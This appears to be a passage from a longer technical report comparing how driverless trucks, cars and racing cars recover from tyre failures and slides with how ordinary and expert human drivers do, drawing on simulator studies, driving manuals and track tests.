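Warning triangles work better than cab-mounted beacons where the road hides the truck. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver has to place one between 100 and 500 feet away, towards the obstruction, where approaching traffic will see it before the truck comes into view. A driverless truck can compensate only by stopping in a more visible place, which it can't always reach on a burst steer tyre. Beacons also fail if the truck loses electrical power, unless they have their own battery.

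### First responders and towing

Police and firefighters often reach a stopped vehicle before the company does. California requires operators of driverless cars to keep a communication link with the vehicle and to give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact remote staff, tell whether the automated system is on, and move the vehicle off the road. A law that took effect in July 2026 also requires a two-way voice link in the car and lets emergency officials tell companies to keep their fleets out of an area. Such an order works for cars that can still move, but a car with no phone signal may never receive it.

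How to remove the vehicle depends on the fault. A car with locked wheels won't roll, so a crew has to lift them or use a flatbed. An electric car with permanent-magnet motors generally needs a flatbed too, because its motors generate current when the wheels turn. Removing a loaded 36-tonne truck takes a heavy wrecker, which may be an hour or more away on a rural interstate. A mechanic can often replace a burst tyre on the shoulder, but has to work beside moving traffic.

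The EU regulation lets a vehicle leave its stopped state only after a person or the vehicle's self-checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. For a flat battery or a failed computer, the car can largely check this itself. A new tyre is harder to check. The pressure sensor can confirm that it is inflated, but someone still has to retighten the wheel nuts after some driving, as with any wheel change.

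## Comparison with expert human drivers

Within seconds of a tyre failing, a good driver notices it, keeps the vehicle on the road and picks a place to stop. Whether software can match human drivers at this depends on which drivers it is compared with.

Three groups count as experts. Test drivers cause failures on closed tracks and usually know which one is coming. Racing drivers spend whole laps at the limit of grip, on circuits they have memorised. Long-haul truck drivers cover around 100,000 miles a year and learn to judge weather, loads and worn parts, though few get to practise handling a burst steer tyre. Companies mostly compare their cars with the average driver, not with any of these groups.

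### Ordinary drivers when a tread comes off

In *Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios* (2003), Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues tested 108 ordinary drivers aged 18 to 65 in a US government driving simulator, a moving dome that reproduces the forces of driving. The drivers thought they were judging the simulator's realism. As they drove an SUV at about 75 mph on a straight highway, the tread peeled off one rear tyre over four seconds, with recorded noise and vibration. The tyre kept its air but lost most of its grip. Each driver then repeated the test knowing that a tyre would fail.

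Tread failure caused 55% of drivers to lose control when it came as a surprise and 20% when they expected it. The result also depended heavily on the vehicle. The researchers simulated three vehicles that differed in understeer gradient, which is the extra angle the front wheels need for each g of cornering. Losing the tread reduced the gradient by about 3.5° per g, which made one of them oversteer.

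| Simulated vehicle | Understeer gradient, sound tyres | Lost control when surprised | Lost control when forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7° per g | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.4° per g | 50% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.4° per g | 97% | 39% |

None of the surprised drivers braked first. Two-thirds steered first, and 66% of those lost control. The other third did nothing for 15 seconds, while the SUV travelled half a kilometre, until an experimenter in the back seat told them what had happened. Of the forewarned drivers, 58% braked first, and 94% of those came to a controlled stop. Turning the wheel at full speed was the main mistake. In a separate calculation at 60 mph, turning the steering wheel 15° was enough to spin the third vehicle, and 26° was enough to spin the first.

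Before the second run, half of the drivers also received instructions to keep straight, brake gradually, then pull off the road. About 20% lost control with or without these instructions. Because the surprise run always came first, practice may explain some of the improvement on the second.

In *An Analysis of Driver Reactions to Tire Failures*, Rucoba, Carr and colleagues argued that the simulator made the failure much too dangerous. They worked for Carr Engineering, a consultancy that had presented at a 2001 meeting between NHTSA and Ford, whose Explorer was one of the vehicles that had raised concern about tread loss. By their measurements, a real tyre without its tread can produce about three times as much sideways force at large slip angles as the simulated one. They also noted that the second and third simulated vehicles did not represent any real model, and that the makers of the simulation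 had checked the first only up to 50 mph.

The criticism of Ranney and colleagues' tyre model is persuasive, because they themselves described it as a worst case. Evidence from real vehicles also supports it. *Steering and Handling Performance During a Full Tire Tread Belt Separation* (2011) describes highway-speed tests on 17 vehicles in which drivers needed only small steering corrections to stay in their lane.

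Rucoba and colleagues' recount is less convincing. They counted every driver who carried on for 15 seconds without reacting as having kept control, which raised the success rate in the first vehicle from 83% to 94%. But four of those drivers lost control when they tried to slow down or pull over, which anyone with a failed tyre has to do eventually. The 55% figure is therefore probably too high for real roads. The benefit of being ready is easier to believe, because the drivers faced the same tyre both times.

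Ranney and colleagues wrote that experienced test drivers who expect a tread to separate "can easily maintain control". These drivers benefit from expecting the failure as well as from their skill. Software can be prepared for a tyre to fail at any time, with its response already chosen, even if it lacks their skill.

### What truck drivers learn to do

Georgia's commercial driving manual (Georgia DDS, *Driving Emergencies*) tells truck drivers to hold the wheel firmly when a tyre fails, stay off the brake until the vehicle has slowed, then brake very gently and pull off the road. Drivers need both hands on the wheel before the failure, because a failed front tyre can twist it out of their grip. In the 1975 truck tests, the steering torque peaked near 80 N·m. Resisting that on a 46 cm wheel takes a pull of about 350 N at the rim, roughly the weight of a 36 kg load. A steering motor can supply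 that torque without advance preparation.

Working drivers give similar advice. Marshall McKoy, a company driver quoted in Overdrive's *Vital seconds*, said that the response "has to be like second nature". The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking goes further than the official manual and recommends applying full throttle, then correcting the drift, then slowing gradually once the truck is stable.

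Full throttle after a steer tyre bursts barely changes a truck's speed. At 65 mph, a 36-tonne truck with 300 kW at its wheels can push forwards with about 10,300 N. Normal drag cancels about half of that, and the burst tyre adds 8,000 to 10,700 N of drag. The truck therefore keeps slowing, at around 0.1 m/s² instead of 0.4 m/s² with the driver's foot off the pedal. The advice to accelerate may work partly because it keeps the driver from braking.

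The truck advice and the simulator study, in which drivers who braked first did best, seem to conflict but cover different failures. The study concerned an SUV with a rear tyre that still held air, while the truck advice is mainly about a steer tyre with no air, which braking presses harder into the road. Both support slowing down before turning the wheel sharply. Software can store a separate response for each case, whereas a driver has to remember the right one after a loud bang.

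### Kodiak's claim to beat the average driver

In Kodiak's account of its track tests, Wendel wrote that the software can handle blowouts "better than the average human driver", but gave no human results for comparison. The nearest available figures come from the 1975 tests, in which drivers who knew the burst was coming drifted about 70 cm on average at 50 mph. Kodiak's truck moved less than 15 cm at 35 mph. Even if drift grew with the square of speed, the truck would move less than about 31 cm at 50 mph.

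The comparison favours Kodiak, but its trucks, tyres and steering gear were 47 years newer, and both tests were on a straight road. Wendel also reported that a person would have struggled to hit the spike squarely every time, while the software passed the same spot so reliably that engineers could place the spike in its path. This is decent evidence of precision in normal driving.

So the claim is plausible for a straight road at moderate speed, but it is modest, since the average motorist has never driven a heavy truck. Comparing the software with a licensed truck driver, and then with a veteran, would be more useful. None of the blowout tests described in earlier sections tested software and an expert driver in the same blowout, although a manufacturer may have done so privately.

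### Catching a slide

Experts differ most visibly from ordinary drivers once the rear tyres start to slide. The remedy is countersteering, which means turning the front wheels towards the slide. For a car with wheelbase L on a bend of radius R, the front-wheel angle that holds the bend is

δ = L/R + α_f − α_r

where α_f and α_r are the slip angles of the front and rear tyres. Suppose L is 2.8 m, R is 100 m and all four tyres slip by 4°. The driver needs 1.6° of steering. If a bump or too much power raises the rear slip angle to 7°, the required angle becomes −1.4°, so the front wheels have to point slightly out of the bend.

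Drivers have to correct a slide quickly. With the rear wheels locked at 65 mph, a small swing of the tail doubles about every 0.15 s, so it grows about tenfold if the driver takes 0.5 s to respond. Georgia's Department of Driver Services tells truck drivers to treat an emergency swerve and the countersteer after it as a single action, because a driver who isn't prepared to countersteer won't do it in time.

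Drifting means holding such a slide on purpose. The driver keeps the rear tyres past the point of peak grip, steers with the front tyres, and uses the throttle to divide the rear grip between pushing the car forwards and holding it in the bend. The car would spin within moments if the driver stopped making corrections.

Researchers at Stanford University, led by Chris Gerdes, did much of the early work on software that controls a car beyond the normal limits of grip. In 2010 their self-driving Audi TTS, Shelley, climbed the Pikes Peak road in Colorado in 27 minutes, about ten minutes slower than an expert might have managed in the same car. MARTY, a DeLorean that the group converted to electric drive, later drifted through a course marked out with obstacles. These cars showed that a computer could drive this way on routes the researchers had prepared.

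#### The 2026 stability controller

*Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that corrects slides in a driverless racing car. One of its three parts limits wheel slip, another brakes single front wheels to stop a spin, and the third countersteers. When the rear slip angle exceeds the front one, the software subtracts the difference from the commanded steering angle. In the example above, this gives 1.6° − 3° = −1.4°.

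Ordinary stability control uses the brakes and leaves the steering to the driver, but a self-driving car's software can use both. On the racing car, the steering responds in about 30 ms, or 2 m of travel at 250 km/h, and the brakes in about 150 ms, or 10 m. Steering also slows the car less, so the software uses it sooner than the brakes.

In a simulation with 20% less sideways grip at the rear, the car spun in the first bend without countersteering or braking by the control system. With countersteering alone it spun in the last bend, and with both it finished the lap. Using both also gave more warning of a spin. Without them, the fastest setting was the last one before a spin, so an engineer could not tell whether a slightly faster setting would be safe.

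The team then ran a real car for about 40 hours of track time without a crash, a spin or a damaged tyre. In one incident, too much throttle out of a left-hand bend started a spin, and the software countered it with steering and brakes. This is much stronger evidence than simulation alone, though the team adjusted the thresholds by hand for this car, and the system leaves understeer to the main controller.

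### Lap times against professionals

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) runs driverless cars based on those of Super Formula, Japan's top single-seater series. Humans can drive the same kind of car, which makes lap times unusually easy to compare.

| When and where | Human driver | Gap to the best driverless lap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Abu Dhabi | Professional | About 10 s |
| 2025 testing, Abu Dhabi | Daniil Kvyat, formerly of Formula 1 | Under 1 s |
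| November 2025 event, Abu Dhabi | Daniil Kvyat | About 1.6 s |
| September 2026 testing, Imola | Juju Noda, Super Formula driver | Under 0.85 s |

The 2024 and Imola figures come from the league, as reported in NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026), and the testing figure comes from Pitschi and colleagues. TUM (2025) reported that its car lapped in 59.13 s at the November event and described the performance as on a par with a professional's. That description was generous, since a gap of 1.6 s a lap would add up to 32 s over a 20-lap race. Semafor's *AI race cars are catching up to human drivers* (2025) reported the same gap and said that Kvyat failed to make up the driverless car's head start.

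A human benchmark can also be easy to beat. Awan (2025) reported in *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification* that a driverless car beat one in October, and Wilde (2025) mentioned more than one such case in *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing*. Kvyat was still clearly faster a few weeks later, so the benchmark was presumably well short of an expert's best.

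Racing other cars is harder than racing the clock. At Imola, a collision during a fight for position reportedly put two of the five driverless cars out. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) concludes that driverless racing cars are close to humans on lap time, and that their delay between sensing and acting is now comparable with human reaction time. But driverless racing cars generally don't model risk, so they can't compare the chance of a crash with the benefit of gaining a place. Deciding whether a vehicle with a burst tyre should move to the shoulder or stay in its lane involves a similar trade-off.

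### What a race track leaves out

When a car set an autonomous lap record at the Nürburgring in June 2026, Kalmowitz (2026) asked in *I Am Unmoved By The Autonomous Nürburgring Lap Record* who the record helped. For faulty vehicles on public roads, the stability software is more useful than the lap times.

Racing teams know the track, and those at Imola had nine days of testing there, whereas a truck meets each patch of ice once. Racing tyres are also fresh, warm and well understood. Wings that press the car onto the track helped TUM's car reach a sideways acceleration of 29.5 m/s², nearly four times what a road car can manage on dry asphalt. The team also had a simulation that closely matched the car's behaviour.

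A burst tyre makes such a model wrong. The TUM software uses the stiffness of the rear tyres to calculate how far the car's heading should differ from its direction of travel. A rear burst would nearly halve that stiffness on the hatchback modelled earlier. The rear slip angle would then exceed the front one in every bend, and the countersteering rule would keep reducing the steering even when the car was under control. The car would run wide unless the main controller compensated. Engineers could update the model after a burst, but the published tests don't cover a damaged car.

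The best evidence on unfamiliar conditions comes from Bergerhoff and colleagues, who compared their driverless student racing car with a person who had never driven the car or seen the track. Both set similar times on the first lap, when the human skidded after misjudging the grip. The human reached his best pace by about the third lap, while the software improved gradually and was still about 3 s slower on the tenth.

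The test involved one driver on one small track, but it measured the ability that matters after a fault, which is learning quickly how an unfamiliar vehicle behaves. Software driving a truck with a burst steer tyre must also adapt to unfamiliar handling, but in much less time than ten laps.

### Reading faint cues

Expert drivers often act before a fault is obvious. Software has an equivalent for each cue they use, but these equivalents are at different stages of development.

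Rucoba and colleagues found in vehicle tests that a separating tread makes the vehicle shake, with growing noise and a slight pull to one side. When Ranney's team cut tyres to record the sound, the treads came off after 2 to 10 miles at 70 to 75 mph, so an attentive driver may have a few minutes to react. A pressure sensor would not detect the separation, because the tyre still holds air. Motion sensors can detect the shaking, and software could tell a failing tread from an unbalanced wheel by checking whether the vibration grows over several miles. No published test seems to show a driverless vehicle stopping for this reason.

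Human drivers also miss such cues. In a quarter of the simulator runs, the driver had to be told about the failure, though Rucoba and colleagues attributed this to the simulator's unrealistic noise and vibration. Georgia DDS warns that the driver of a truck with paired tyres may find a failed one only by getting out to look. A pressure sensor in each tyre detects failures more reliably.

When the front tyres start to hydroplane, drivers feel the steering go light. Software can detect the same change from the steering motor's current, which the motor's controller can measure more precisely than hands can feel it through power steering. Holding the wheel still, as an expert would, is harder, and there are no public tests of that response on a hydroplaning car.

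If the brakes fail, Georgia's Department of Driver Services tells drivers to shift to a lower gear, pump the pedal and use the parking brake, then look for an open field, an uphill side street or an escape ramp. Self-driving systems already have counterparts to the first three steps in their backup brakes and control allocation. Their maps can include escape ramps, but fields are more difficult because a planner that treats everything beyond the road edge as forbidden will never choose one, even when it is the least bad option.

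An expert also tests a damaged vehicle with small movements of the steering wheel and pedals to find out what still works. Software can do the same and could measure the response more exactly, but Bergerhoff and colleagues' result suggests that people still make better use of a few seconds of experience.

Oregon's commercial driving manual teaches drivers to read other people's intentions from small signs, such as a turn of the head before a lane change. The same habit helps at a flooded road, where drivers can judge the water's depth by watching the cars ahead. Self-driving cars constantly track nearby vehicles, so they have the raw information, though the Waymo car that got stuck under a bridge in Atlanta evidently didn't use it well.

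The Oregon manual also advises drivers to plan for an emergency as soon as a hazard appears, and software is better at this. Kodiak's trucks keep a fallback path ready at all times, which few human drivers do.

### Can machines simply avoid these situations?

Supporters of automation can argue that a self-driving vehicle doesn't need an expert's recovery skills if it avoids the situations that require them. It never has to hurry, it can slow down for rain, and its operator can check every tyre each night. This argument is largely right for hydroplaning.

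These crashes are also rare. In police data from the 1990s, burst tyres were involved in about 1.7 truck crashes per billion miles. At that rate, 1,000 trucks driving 100,000 miles a year each would have one such crash about every six years. A company could therefore reasonably spend more effort on preventing everyday mistakes than on recovering from rare emergencies.

But avoiding trouble depends on noticing it early, and the evidence on software is thinnest for that skill. Experienced drivers also avoid trouble, by reading the faint cues described above. A vehicle that can't recognise a failing tread or judge the depth of a flood has to compensate by driving slowly or not at all. Waymo did the latter when it closed its San Francisco service in November.

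Some faults also give even a careful driver no warning, such as the tyre burst by a rock on a Waymo in Phoenix and the electrical contactors that could open suddenly in some Teslas. Driving more slowly makes the consequences less severe, but a very slow truck is also a hazard. If a truck's tyre bursts at 65 mph in a bend, the steering must be corrected within about a second to keep the truck in its lane, however well the trip was planned.
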